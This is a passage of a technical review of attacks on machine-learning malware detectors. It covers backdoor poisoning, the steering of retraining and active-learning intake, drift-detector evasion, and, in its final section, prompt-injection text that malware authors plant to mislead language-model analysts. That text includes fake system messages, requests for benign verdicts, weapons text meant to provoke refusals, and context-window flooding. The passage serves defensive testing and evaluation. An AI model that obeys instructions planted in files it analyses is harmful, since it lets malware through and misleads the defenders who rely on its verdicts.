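*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) attacks detectors that read raw bytes. It assumes that the developer updates the detector by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new files. The attacker doesn't have to find benign programs that resemble malware, because RAMP makes them.

It does this by running an evasion attack backwards. For a benign program x, the attacker searches for added bytes δ that

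maximise L(f(x + δ), benign),

where f is the current detector. The program is still harmless, but the detector now scores it as malware. The attacker then puts the trigger in a separate part of the file. As with the toy programs that had suspicious features, the model has a large error to correct, and the trigger offers an easy way to do it.

The training set had 32,000 files, so rates of 1% and 10% mean 320 and 3,200 planted files. The table shows average backdoor success over five runs for MalConv and a newer version, MalConvGCG. RAMP placed the extra bytes either in unused space or in a new gap before the program's first section:

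| Detector and planted files | Trigger alone | RAMP, unused space | RAMP, new gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 320 | 5% | 73% | 65% |
| MalConv, 3,200 | 31% | 73% | 77% |
| MalConvGCG, 320 | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| MalConvGCG, 3,200 | 27% | 46% | 38% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Success on MalConv averaged 73% and 65% over five runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points, although Xin and colleagues summarise the result as over 90% success with 1% poisoning. On MalConvGCG, the gain with 320 files is smaller than the variation between runs.

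The result changed with a better trigger, taken from an earlier attack. With that trigger, adding RAMP raised success against MalConvGCG from 65% to over 99%, again with 320 planted files. But the trigger was designed to fool detectors by itself, and the study gives no success rate against an unpoisoned detector, so some of the 65% could be evasion.

Most of the planted files kept their benign labels. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 planted files to VirusTotal, where each was flagged by about 0.5 engines on average and only 1% reached five detections. EMBER2024's rule would exclude more than 1% of them, because it requires zero detections for a benign label. When the search started from bytes copied from malware, 97% of the files reached five detections and the backdoor didn't work.

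The researchers checked whether the altered programs were intact by testing whether software could parse 1,000 files of each kind. They considered it unnecessary to run any, so the test doesn't show whether malware with the trigger added would still work.

### Effective triggers and detectable ones

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only their values. They trained tree models on 120,000 files from EMBER's 2018 data and 208,000 64-bit Windows files from EMBER2024. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that means 1,200 and 2,080 planted files, respectively. They also measured how many of the planted files an Isolation Forest found. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats files that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalies.

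The results below are averages of three runs in which the attacker planted the trigger in benign files that resembled malware:

| Trigger values | Success, 2018 | Planted files found, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Planted files found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Weakly informative values that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
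| Blended trigger of Severi and colleagues | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values from representative benign files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Rare values make a strong trigger because hardly any other training files contradict the association, but they also make the planted files easy to separate from the rest. Values typical of benign software hide the planted files, but the model learns less from those files because it already has many examples with the same values. The rows in between are the most worrying for a developer because the attack succeeds almost as often and most of the planted files remain.

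The choice of benign files mattered even more on the newer data. When Utomo and colleagues picked them at random, no trigger succeeded more than 18% of the time.

The success rates come from models trained before any planted files were filtered out. For the high values on the 2018 data, the filter would remove about 76 of the 1,200 planted files, so the backdoor would probably survive. A filter that finds 99% would leave 12, which might still be too many, since Tian and colleagues needed only 30 against a neural network. A tester has to retrain after filtering and measure backdoor success again.

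### What the filters discard

Activation clustering assumes that a neural network responds differently inside to planted files than to ordinary benign ones. It splits each class into two groups by the values in the network's last hidden layer and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Tree models have no such layer, so Severi and colleagues clustered the files by the 32 most important features instead.

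The spectral signature method scores each file by its position along the direction of greatest variation in the data, where planted files should stand out. It then removes the files with the highest scores, in this case the top 15%.

The table compares these methods with Isolation Forest. The first four columns of figures refer to EMBER's tree model with 6,000 planted files, and the last two to Tian and colleagues' neural network with 30. Both training sets had about 300,000 benign files:

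| Method | Conspicuous trigger, planted files removed | Benign files discarded | Blended trigger, planted files removed | Benign files discarded | Tian and colleagues, planted files removed | Benign files discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 | 2 | 39,343 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 | not tested | not tested |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 | 0 | 6,839 |

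Deleting 15% of the benign files at random would remove about 900 of the 6,000 planted files. The spectral method removed 962 planted files when the trigger was conspicuous, barely better than chance, and 328 when it was blended, much worse than chance. Clustering also did worse than chance on the blended trigger, removing 27% of the planted files and 38% of the others. These methods remove unusual files, but a blended trigger makes planted files more typical.

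Isolation Forest found every planted file with the conspicuous trigger when it used only the 32 most important features, but it also wrongly flagged about 4% of the benign files. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the planted files.

Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that a model learns planted files unusually fast, so it sets aside the files whose error drops first and then trains the model to unlearn them. RAMP's planted files are designed to be hard to learn. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated none of the 320 planted files on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG. It also reduced clean accuracy from about 99% to 56% on MalConv and 50% on MalConvGCG, on a test set where guessing would score 50%.

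In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) narrow the search by assuming that all files planted in a clean-label attack on a malware detector have benign labels, and that a trigger usually needs influential features to work. Their method clusters the benign files on such features and isolates suspicious clusters step by step. They report reductions in attack success of up to 90%, with poisoning rates as high as 5%, which would be 30,000 files in a training set of EMBER's size. The second assumption may not always hold, since the features in Tian and colleagues' Android trigger stayed outside the 100 most benign ones even after poisoning.

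A developer can also make triggers harder to plant by removing rare values before training. Tian and colleagues cut off extreme values and merged ranges that held few values with their neighbours. After this change, 30 planted files no longer created a backdoor on EMBER, but with 2,000 planted files the network still caught only 41% of triggered malware. The false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%, which is about 2,600 more false alarms per million benign files.

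### Retraining on trusted data

Retraining on files the developer trusts discards nothing, but it may not remove the backdoor. In the toy detector's case, no trusted file contains T, so these files provide no evidence for changing T's weight of −3.5.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor by first cutting the parts of a network that clean files barely activate. On MalConv, it lowered the RAMP backdoor's success rate only from 95% to 89%, which suggests that the backdoor also used parts that clean files need.

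Selective amnesia is a more drastic method that trains the network on random labels until it can no longer do its task or respond to the trigger, then retrains it on trusted data. In their 2024 study, Severi and colleagues tried this on a detector of malicious network traffic. Trusted data equal to 1% of the training set was too little to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't prevent it completely. For EMBER, 5% would be 30,000 files, which would take one analyst about 15 working years at an hour per file. The method also applies only to neural networks, since nobody has a clear way to fine-tune a set of decision trees like this.

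Retraining works much better if the developer can recover part of the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a model label everything benign. On the original EMBER features, it proposed 37 features, none of them in the real trigger. After Tian and colleagues removed the rare values, it found six of the trigger's 16 features and three wrong ones. They added all nine to 6,000 malicious files and retrained the detector on those files and 60,000 clean ones. The detector then caught 97% of triggered malware, up from 41%. The same retraining failed without the recovered features.

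### How realistic the attacks are

He and colleagues object that backdoor attacks assume too much, which is a fair criticism of the attacks with the highest success rates. Utomo and colleagues' attacker uses the developer's own training data to choose the trigger, and edits feature lists without building any programs. Severi and colleagues found that their attack lost more than half of its success when the attacker could edit only 17 features. They also tested an attacker who could edit only those features and had a surrogate model and a fifth of the training data. With 6,000 planted files, the share of triggered malware that the tree-based detector caught fell by only about 11 percentage points, and with 24,000 it fell by about 40.

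RAMP's attacker doesn't need to know the detector's features but does need its scores. The search tries 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, which takes 1,000 queries per planted file and at least 320,000 for the smallest attack in the table. Antivirus products mostly return only a verdict, and a service that monitors queries could notice this many. The attacker could run the search on a surrogate model instead, but Xin and colleagues didn't test this.

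If the developer keeps one eligible file in 50, as in the earlier example, an attacker who needs 6,000 files in the training set has to submit 300,000, which is hard to do unnoticed. An attacker who needs only 30 has to submit 1,500. Removing near-duplicates would help less here than against label spoofing, because the attacker can put the trigger in thousands of unrelated programs.

The objection is therefore weakest for the attack that needs the fewest files. Tian and colleagues built their planted files from separate data, used only editable features and tested real programs in a sandbox, but they assumed that the attacker knew the feature set and the type of model. EMBER's features are public, so this attack is a serious concern for developers who use them with a neural network, and less of a concern for those with private features and a tree model.

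A developer who finds no trigger can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed. To test the search, the developer can plant a known trigger in a copy of the training set, preferably a blended one in benign files that resemble malware, and run the usual checks on the resulting model. This takes at least three models: one trained without the planted files, one trained with them, and one trained on the files left after filtering. The useful results are how often the same triggered malware evades each model, how many benign files the filter discards, and the false positive rate after filtering.

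## Keeping retraining from being steered

A developer who has cleaned the training data and searched the model for triggers has to do both again at the next update. How soon an update is needed depends on how quickly the detector's performance declines. EMBER2024's model held up well over 12 weeks, but in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), an Android detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Each update takes in new files from outside, too many to label by hand, so software usually selects which ones an analyst sees. An attacker who can predict which files it will select can influence the next model without falsifying any labels.

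### How software picks the files to label

A drift detector looks for files that are unlike the training data. CADE, one of the best-known for malware, uses an autoencoder that compresses each file into a short list of numbers. Training places files of the same class close together and the two classes far apart. CADE then measures the distance d between a new file and the centre of a class. If m is the median distance for that class's training files and b a fixed constant,

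anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m).

A file's overall score is the lower of its two class scores, so a file counts as unfamiliar only if it fits neither class. If b = 1 and m = 2 for both classes, a file at distance 3 from the benign centre and 9 from the malicious one has class scores of 0.5 and 3.5, so its overall score is 0.5. A file at distances 10 and 12 has class scores of 4 and 5, so its overall score is 4.

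Transcendent, another drift detector, computes a p-value for each class, which is the share of the class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. The p-value for the predicted class is the file's credibility, and 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class is its confidence. If a file labelled benign has p-values of 0.6 for benign and 0.1 for malicious, the product of credibility and confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If its p-values are instead 0.05 and 0.3, the product is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and the file goes near the top of the list for review.

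CADE and Transcendent can disagree about the same file because CADE measures its distance from the centre of a class, while Transcendent usually measures its distance from a decision boundary. If a file on the benign side lies far beyond ordinary benign programs, it is far from both the benign centre and the boundary. CADE therefore rates it as unusual, while Transcendent rates it as very typical of benign files.

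Attackers use active learning to train surrogates, but developers can also use it to choose which files to label when they can label only a few. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes several selection rules. Three of them pick the files the detector is least certain about, as measured by the smallest gap between the two most probable classes, the lowest confidence, or the highest entropy. With only two classes, malicious and benign, all three pick the files whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. CoreSet instead picks a varied set, so that every file in the intake is similar to one that an analyst labels.

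### Half the budget from 0.4% of the intake

Suppose a developer receives 50,000 files and can afford to have 400 labelled. An attacker has planted 200 of the files, which is

200 / 50,000 = 0.4% of the intake.

If the developer chose at random, the analysts would see 400 × 0.004 = 1.6 planted files on average. But if the attacker has made all 200 look uncertain or unfamiliar and the software selects every one, they take up

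200 / 400 = 50% of the labelling budget.

The planted files enter the training data, and 200 real files that the detector can't classify reliably go unlabelled. How much the planted files matter depends on how the developer updates the model. Retraining on a million older files plus the 400 new ones gives a poisoning rate of 0.02%, while fine-tuning the existing model on only the new files gives 50%. Even the low rate may be enough for a backdoor, since Tian and colleagues needed just 30 planted files against a neural network.

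Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could steer retraining even if analysts label every app correctly, by crafting apps that the researchers' selection method would choose. They say every active learning scheme in the literature shares this weakness, and they call defending against it an open problem. Their method can work with only 50 labels a month, about 1% of the apps in their data, so 50 well-made apps could use up a month's labels.

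*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested such an attack on active learning in general. The attack starts with samples near the decision boundary, adds the poison, and adjusts the poisoned samples to make the model even less certain about them. It succeeded up to 94% of the time, a 43% improvement over random selection. This is good evidence that the selection rule can help an attacker, but malware authors would also have to turn the adjusted samples into real programs.

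### Poisoning an automatic intake

Some developers let an automatic rule accept and label most new files. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates an attack on such a system for Windows programs. The attacker has partial, or "gray-box", knowledge of the system. They know the features and have public data, but have neither the developer's private training files nor the model. The attacker trains a surrogate model, adds imports and sections from benign programs to malware, and submits the altered files.

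In the main test, the planted malware entered the training data with benign labels. The table shows how the retrained detector performed on ordinary files. The last column is the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random benign one:

| Additions to each planted file | Poisoning rate | Malware caught | False positive rate | Malware scored above benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 99.2% |
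| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 99.2% |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| 2 of each | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| 5 of each | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 99.2% |
| 8 of each | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 99.2% |

The smallest alteration did the most damage, even though it had the lowest poisoning rate. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the decision boundary. But the detector's threshold also rose in that test, from 0.60 to 0.79, and false alarms fell by more than two-thirds. The values in the last column hardly changed, so the model separated the two classes about as well as before. The stricter threshold may account for much of the lost detection. Comparing the detectors at the same false positive rate would show whether it does.

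Performance stayed stable when the planted files had correct labels, so any damage came from the wrong labels. The test also doesn't measure whether *altered* malware now passes, which is probably what the attacker cares about most. In the experiment from *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, mislabelled files at a rate of 0.5% had a large effect on altered malware and almost none on ordinary files.

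As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues trained three models, one on byte statistics, one on text and libraries, and one on file structure. A new file enters the training set automatically only if all three agree on it. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, which had eight additions of each kind. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, and the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%, so combining them added very little. They give no such rates for the files with two added imports, which did the most damage, but they report that the structural model generally detects added imports easily.

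The filter also kept only 84.5% of clean files. In the invented intake, it would hold back about 7,700 of the 49,800 clean files along with 191 of the 200 planted ones. Only 2.4% of these 7,900 files would be planted, and the analysts could look at 400 of them. The developer would have to discard most of the rest unseen, probably including new kinds of software that the update was meant to cover. The results are preliminary, since the experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 program files and poisoned the detector in a single step.

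### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

If analysts review whatever a drift detector flags, malware has to get past both the classifier and the review. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both at once in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their setup, analysts examine the 500 most unfamiliar files in a month's intake and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the file isn't among those 500. The intake was 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps, so the analysts saw 8% or 12% of it, far more than the 0.8% in the invented example.

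The attacker knows the features and a tenth of the training data, and uses a surrogate of either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder to compute one set of changes to apply to all malware. Yang and colleagues edited feature lists without building any programs, though for Windows they edited only 17 features that an attacker can actually change.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, the success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the permitted change grew fourfold. But when CADE was also used, increasing already large changes even further could lower the combined success rate. The extreme feature values were unlike anything in the training data, so the autoencoder placed the files far from the benign centre.

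Large changes computed with a surrogate classifier push malware deep into the benign side, where Transcendent rated the files as typical. On the Windows data, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it measured fit inside the ordinary classifier instead of the autoencoder, because ordinary training doesn't force the two classes as far apart.

Yang and colleagues then used the same changes as a backdoor trigger. They added the trigger to benign files, kept the correct labels and retrained both models. Every new file in the update came from the attacker, which is worse for the developer than losing half the labelling budget. Even so, planting more files could reduce the combined success rate. To reconstruct the planted files, the autoencoder has to encode them differently from one another, and when there is too little space near the benign centre, it moves files with the trigger outwards.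 In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of these files from the centre rose from 1.15 with 100 planted files to 2.33 with 1,000. In a larger autoencoder it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so a developer can't rely on this effect.

The high success rates against the poisoned classifier are weak evidence of the backdoor's effect. With the largest changes, the classifier missed 100% of altered malware both before and after poisoning. Poisoning made a visible difference with the smallest changes, where 1,000 planted files raised the success rate from 78% to 86%.

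### Why He and colleagues found drift detection so effective

In one of two experiments on Android detectors, He and colleagues used AdvDroidZero to alter 1,000 malicious apps that Drebin had caught and 1,000 that APIGraph had caught. With 10 to 30 queries per app, 502 to 600 evaded Drebin and 392 to 551 evaded APIGraph. Transcendent then flagged a high share of these evasive apps, and one version flagged nearly all of them. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) also cites earlier research in which a drift detector unexpectedly caught adversarial malware.

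This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | He and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | separate search for each app, with queries | one set of changes for all malware, without queries |
| Aim | a benign verdict | a benign verdict, or closeness to CADE's benign centre |
| Drift detector | Transcendent, with linear classifiers | CADE, and Transcendent with neural networks |
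| Files flagged | all below two thresholds | the 500 most unfamiliar |

The results most likely differ because of how far the attacks pushed malware past the decision boundary. A search that needs only a benign verdict can stop as soon as it gets one, which leaves the app close to the boundary, where Transcendent flags apps as suspicious. The large changes in the other study moved malware well past that region. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but a tester could do so by keeping the drift detector fixed and varying how far below the threshold the attack pushes the score.

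The number of flagged files also matters. He and colleagues flagged apps with both low credibility and low confidence, and they tried thresholds at each quartile of the values for correctly classified samples. At the upper quartile, 75% of those samples fall below each threshold, so at least 75% + 75% − 100% = 50% fall below both. A rule that flags half of the ordinary files will also catch many adversarial ones. Even the lower quartile could flag up to 25%, or 12,500 files in an intake of 50,000. He and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are a problem, which real drift makes worse, and suggest using the method soon after training, when there has been little drift.

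Their other experiment tested whether a backdoored model is also easier to evade with an ordinary evasion attack, as earlier research had found for images. They used the Jigsaw Puzzle attack to plant 100 apps for each of seven malware families, then ran AdvDroidZero on 100 malicious apps per model. With triggers that an attacker could build into real apps, the evasion rate rose for four families, fell for two and stayed the same for one. It averaged 35% for the poisoned models and 32% for the clean ones. With only 100 apps per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

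He and colleagues suggest that the search rarely finds the exact combination of features that makes up the trigger. That fits the backdoor results of Yang and colleagues, who added the trigger deliberately. It also means that good results in an evasion test aren't a sign that a model has no backdoor.

### Controls on each update

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to steer the retraining of Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. The controls it recommends also apply to malware detectors, but they are based on experience, and Bursztein gives no measurements of how well each one works.

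The first control, quarantine, keeps new files out of the training set until the developer has checked their source and label. Grouping near-copies before the software chooses files for labelling keeps variants of one program from using up the labelling budget. Grouping won't help if the attacker has put the same trigger into unrelated programs.

Source quotas can help in that case. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional one. The quota should cover the labelling budget as well as the intake, because an attacker who supplies only 0.4% of the intake would probably not exceed any limit on it. If no source can fill more than four of the 400 labelling places, an attacker needs 50 apparently separate sources to take half of them. The developer can also fill some places at random. If 100 are filled this way, the attacker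 could still take 200 of the other 300, but would get only 0.4 of the random ones on average.

When the developer compares each new model with the previous one on a fixed set of trusted files, the test should also include malware altered specifically to evade the new model. In the REPLICANT experiments of McFadden and colleagues, ordinary active learning made hardened detectors more accurate over time but raised the success rate of white-box attacks from 0.1% to 19.4%. None of the test files should ever be used for training. A fixed set also becomes outdated, so the developer needs a second set of recent files to check that the update worked.

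The developer should set the thresholds of the old and new models to give the same false positive rate. Otherwise the effect of a stricter threshold can be mistaken for poisoning, or can hide it. Bursztein also suggests a dark launch, in which the new model processes live traffic without acting on its verdicts, so the developer can see where the two models disagree.

Comparing each model only with the one before can miss slow steering. Suppose the developer accepts any update that lowers the detection rate on the fixed test by less than one percentage point. An attacker who lowers it by half a point each month passes every check, and after a year the rate has fallen six points. Comparing each update with a much older model as well would reveal the total loss. Drift monitoring can't replace this comparison, because *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024)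 shows that commonly used methods can miss changes that follow certain patterns.

If a bad model gets through anyway, the developer can roll back to an earlier one. This requires a saved copy of the earlier model with its threshold and feature extractor, and a list of the files used to train each version. Rolling back doesn't remove planted files from the database, so the next update will bring the problem back unless the developer finds and removes them first. The earlier model may also be poisoned if the attack began before it was trained. An older model also misses more new malware, so the developer may need signatures to catch it for a while.

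The alternative is to keep the poisoned model and update it with correctly labelled new data until it recovers, but this is slow. In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) flipped some of the training labels of Android malware detectors, then updated the detectors by active learning over four years of later apps. The detectors took nine months on average to come within 0.05 of the F1 they would have had without poisoning, and recovery took longer at higher poisoning rates. The experiment poisoned only the original training set, not the updates.

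## Testing language-model analysts against text planted in malware

Some security teams now have a language model read suspicious files and report what they do. An attacker may be able to influence the model by planting a few sentences in the malware, which the model may take as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is closer to evasion than to poisoning because it changes neither the training data nor the model.

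Nearly all the evidence comes from Cisco, Cloudflare, SentinelOne, ESET and Check Point, which sell security products. They benefit when customers worry about new threats, and those that sell several layers of protection also benefit when customers distrust a single AI tool. Still, Cisco, Cloudflare and Check Point report that planted text often fails, which they would have little reason to publish if they only wanted to alarm customers.

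### How text in a file reaches the model

If the file is a script, the analysis software can send the model the script's source code, including comments that programmers write for human readers. If the file is a compiled program, the software can send readable text extracted from it and a reconstruction of the code. The software adds the analyst's question, such as whether the file is malicious, and the model receives everything as one long text. A model that doesn't strictly separate the question from the file can treat a sentence in the file as an instruction, as Fetterman (2026) explains in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from Cisco's research group Talos.

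The software can mark where the file begins and ends, but those marks are also text, and a model may still follow instructions between them. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), today's language models have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

Planting text is much easier than altering a program's code. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, and unused text in a compiled program does nothing, so the malware keeps working. Many of the altered Android apps that Scano and colleagues tested stopped working. The attacker's main disadvantage is not knowing which model the defender uses, what question it receives, or whether a language model reads the file at all.

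A successful injection can do more than change a verdict if the model can take actions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups where a model uses reverse-engineering tools to analyze a program and sometimes has permission to run commands on the analyst's machine.

### What attackers ask for

Some malware authors include text that asks for a benign verdict. FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, opens with a two-line comment in which the author tells AI tools that the script only does harmless arithmetic. In a malware prototype that Check Point Research found in June 2025, the author tried to make a language model ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

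Other attackers try to make the language model refuse to analyze their malware. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, so an attacker can put such a request before the malicious code in the hope that the model stops there. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) relays a report of spyware that begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons.

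An attacker can also plant text that fakes a technical failure, such as a message that the analysis tool has run out of memory. A person who reads it may well stop and start again, and a model working through the file by itself might do the same. The message has to look as if it came from the tool and not from the file.

An attacker can also try to fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. ESET cites a JavaScript package in which one short phrase appears tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If the software cuts the file off at the limit, the model never receives the malicious part, so the attacker does not need to deceive it.

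### Gaslight and GuardBreaker

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses macOS malware that steals browser data and passwords and lets an operator run commands. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, links the malware with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, exhausted memory, full disks and repeated failures, as well as false warnings that the analysis has a security flaw. The malware's author wrapped them in markers like those an analysis tool might use to separate a file's contents from the tool's own instructions.

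Those messages have no function in the program, so they are strong evidence of what the author intended, but they are not evidence that any product failed. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no test of the messages on a language model. It mentions that no static engine on VirusTotal detected the file at the time, but the planted text can't explain that, because signature scanners don't follow instructions.

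Second-hand accounts can present an intended effect as an observed one. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the messages cause analysis tools to misinterpret the malware or abort, and so enable data theft. SentinelLABS had described these effects only as the aim.

ESET found a trick it calls GuardBreaker in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware, and ESET attributes it to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. A comment in the script asks for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code. This is plausible, since the group's malware checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But ESET does not name any scanner that stopped.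 Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so a group might do it even if it expected the trick to work only rarely.

Check Point Research tested its prototype on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The result holds for one clumsily worded text and two models from 2025, but it does not show how often a better text would succeed.

To show that a product failed, a tester needs the product's results on the same malware with and without the planted text, and a record of what the product then did with the file.

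### The 84 samples that Talos collected

Fetterman traced planted text through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Attackers copy this text from one another. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors, and none of those scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL. The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is, because Talos was searching for files with such text.

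The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This could mean that the planted text worked every time on about a third of the files and never on the rest, or that it worked about a third of the time on every file, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

In the second situation, repeating the analysis helps a great deal. If the runs are independent, the chance that the text steers all three of three runs is

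0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.043, or about 4%.

A defender who acts when even one run gives an unsteered answer would then miss few files. In the first situation, three runs are no better than one, and 35% of the files still get through. A defender can only find out which situation is closer to the truth by having the model analyze each file several times and keeping the results for each file separate.

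### Cloudflare's experiment with comments and file size

In March 2026 Cloudflare found a script written for Cloudflare Workers, its service for running customers' small programs on its network. The script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measures how well such notices work.

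The researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed were malicious or abusive. According to Cloudflare, 52% were for phishing, 35% were for proxies or tunnelling, and the rest were for file hosting and streaming abuse. The researchers made 23 variants of each script by inserting between one and 1,000 notices in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian at random points. Seven unnamed models judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. Four were cheaper models and three were described as "frontier".

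| Group of files | Share flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| Average without added notices | 67.3% |
| Notices make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few notices can make a model more likely to judge a file benign, while a great many reveal the attack. The figures by share are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the share depends on the size of the file. Suppose each notice takes up 500 bytes. Twenty of them make up about 9% of a file that was originally 100 KB, but only 0.3% of one that was originally 3 MB. The group below 1% must therefore contain many large files, which the models mostly missed anyway. Similarly, 1,000 notices exceed 25% of the file only if the original script was smaller than 1.5 MB, and the models caught nearly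 all of the smallest scripts even without the notices.

Comparing the same scripts with and without notices avoids this problem. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the original scripts but 67% of them with up to 20 notices added. A few notices hardly changed one frontier model's detection rate, but it flagged 76% of the scripts with 1,000 notices, compared with 67% of the originals. In one group of similar-sized files, 20 notices raised the average detection rate by 4.9 percentage points. Planted text can therefore raise or lower detection, depending on the model and the amount of text.

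File size had the largest effect, even without text meant to persuade the models. Their context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so none could take in a whole file of more than 3 MB. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit at least one model, and may sometimes have removed the malicious code. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it, so a larger context window would solve only part of the problem.

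Three features of the design limit what a defender can take from the results:

- All the scripts were malicious or abusive, so there is no false positive rate, and a model could do well just by flagging every file with such notices.
- The researchers left malformed answers out of the figures by share. With 1,000 notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer, which a real service would have to deal with.
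- There were hardly any repeated runs. One call for each of 23 variants of 100 scripts on seven models comes to 16,100, which is most of the 18,400.

### A paired test with repeated runs

A defender can test a language-model analyst on three versions of each malicious file: the original, a copy with planted text, and, as a control, a copy with neutral text of the same length in the same places. If the model does as badly on the neutral copies as on the planted ones, the extra length is causing the errors, and teaching the model to ignore instructions won't help. The test should also include benign files in the same three versions, to check whether the model flags harmless software just because someone has planted text in it.

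The tester should run every version through the whole pipeline several times with the same settings, then sort the results into correct verdicts, wrong verdicts, refusals and incomplete analyses. An analysis is incomplete if the answer is garbled or missing, or if the model received only part of the file. Partial input is easy to overlook because the answer may look normal. For example, a model with a 376 KB window may call a 3 MB file benign after reading only about an eighth of it.

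Here is an invented result for 100 malicious files with ten runs each, so that every column adds up to 1,000:

| Outcome | Original | Neutral text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (correct) | 900 | 880 | 610 |
| Benign (wrong) | 80 | 90 | 150 |
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 160 |
| Incomplete | 15 | 25 | 80 |

If a tester counts only the 760 runs that produced a valid verdict, the model still caught the malware in 610 of them, or 80%. The other 240 runs ended in refusals or incomplete analyses, and their effect depends on how the pipeline handles them. If it lets a file through unless the model calls it malicious, the malware gets in on 390 of the 1,000 runs, or 39%. If it sends refusals and incomplete analyses to another check, only the 150 wrong verdicts let the malware straight through, or 15%.

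Wrong verdicts rose from 80 to 90 with neutral text and to 150 with planted text, so the content of the planted text accounts for about 60 of the 150.

Ten runs on each of 100 files give less information than single runs on 1,000 different files, because results for the same file tend to be alike. The tester should therefore report for how many files the planted text steered the model in every run, in some runs and in none. It also helps to list the files the model caught only without the planted text and those it caught only with it, because planted text can raise suspicion as well as lower it, as Cloudflare's results show, and an average can hide both effects.

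This test should also be adaptive, so published examples aren't enough. At least one tester should know the model, the wording of the prompt and the delimiters around the file, and should write new text for each of the four aims. The text should appear in different places, since a model may react differently to a block at the top of a file than to single lines scattered through the code. After any fix, the tester needs wording that the developer hasn't seen.

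### Why a missing answer needs another check

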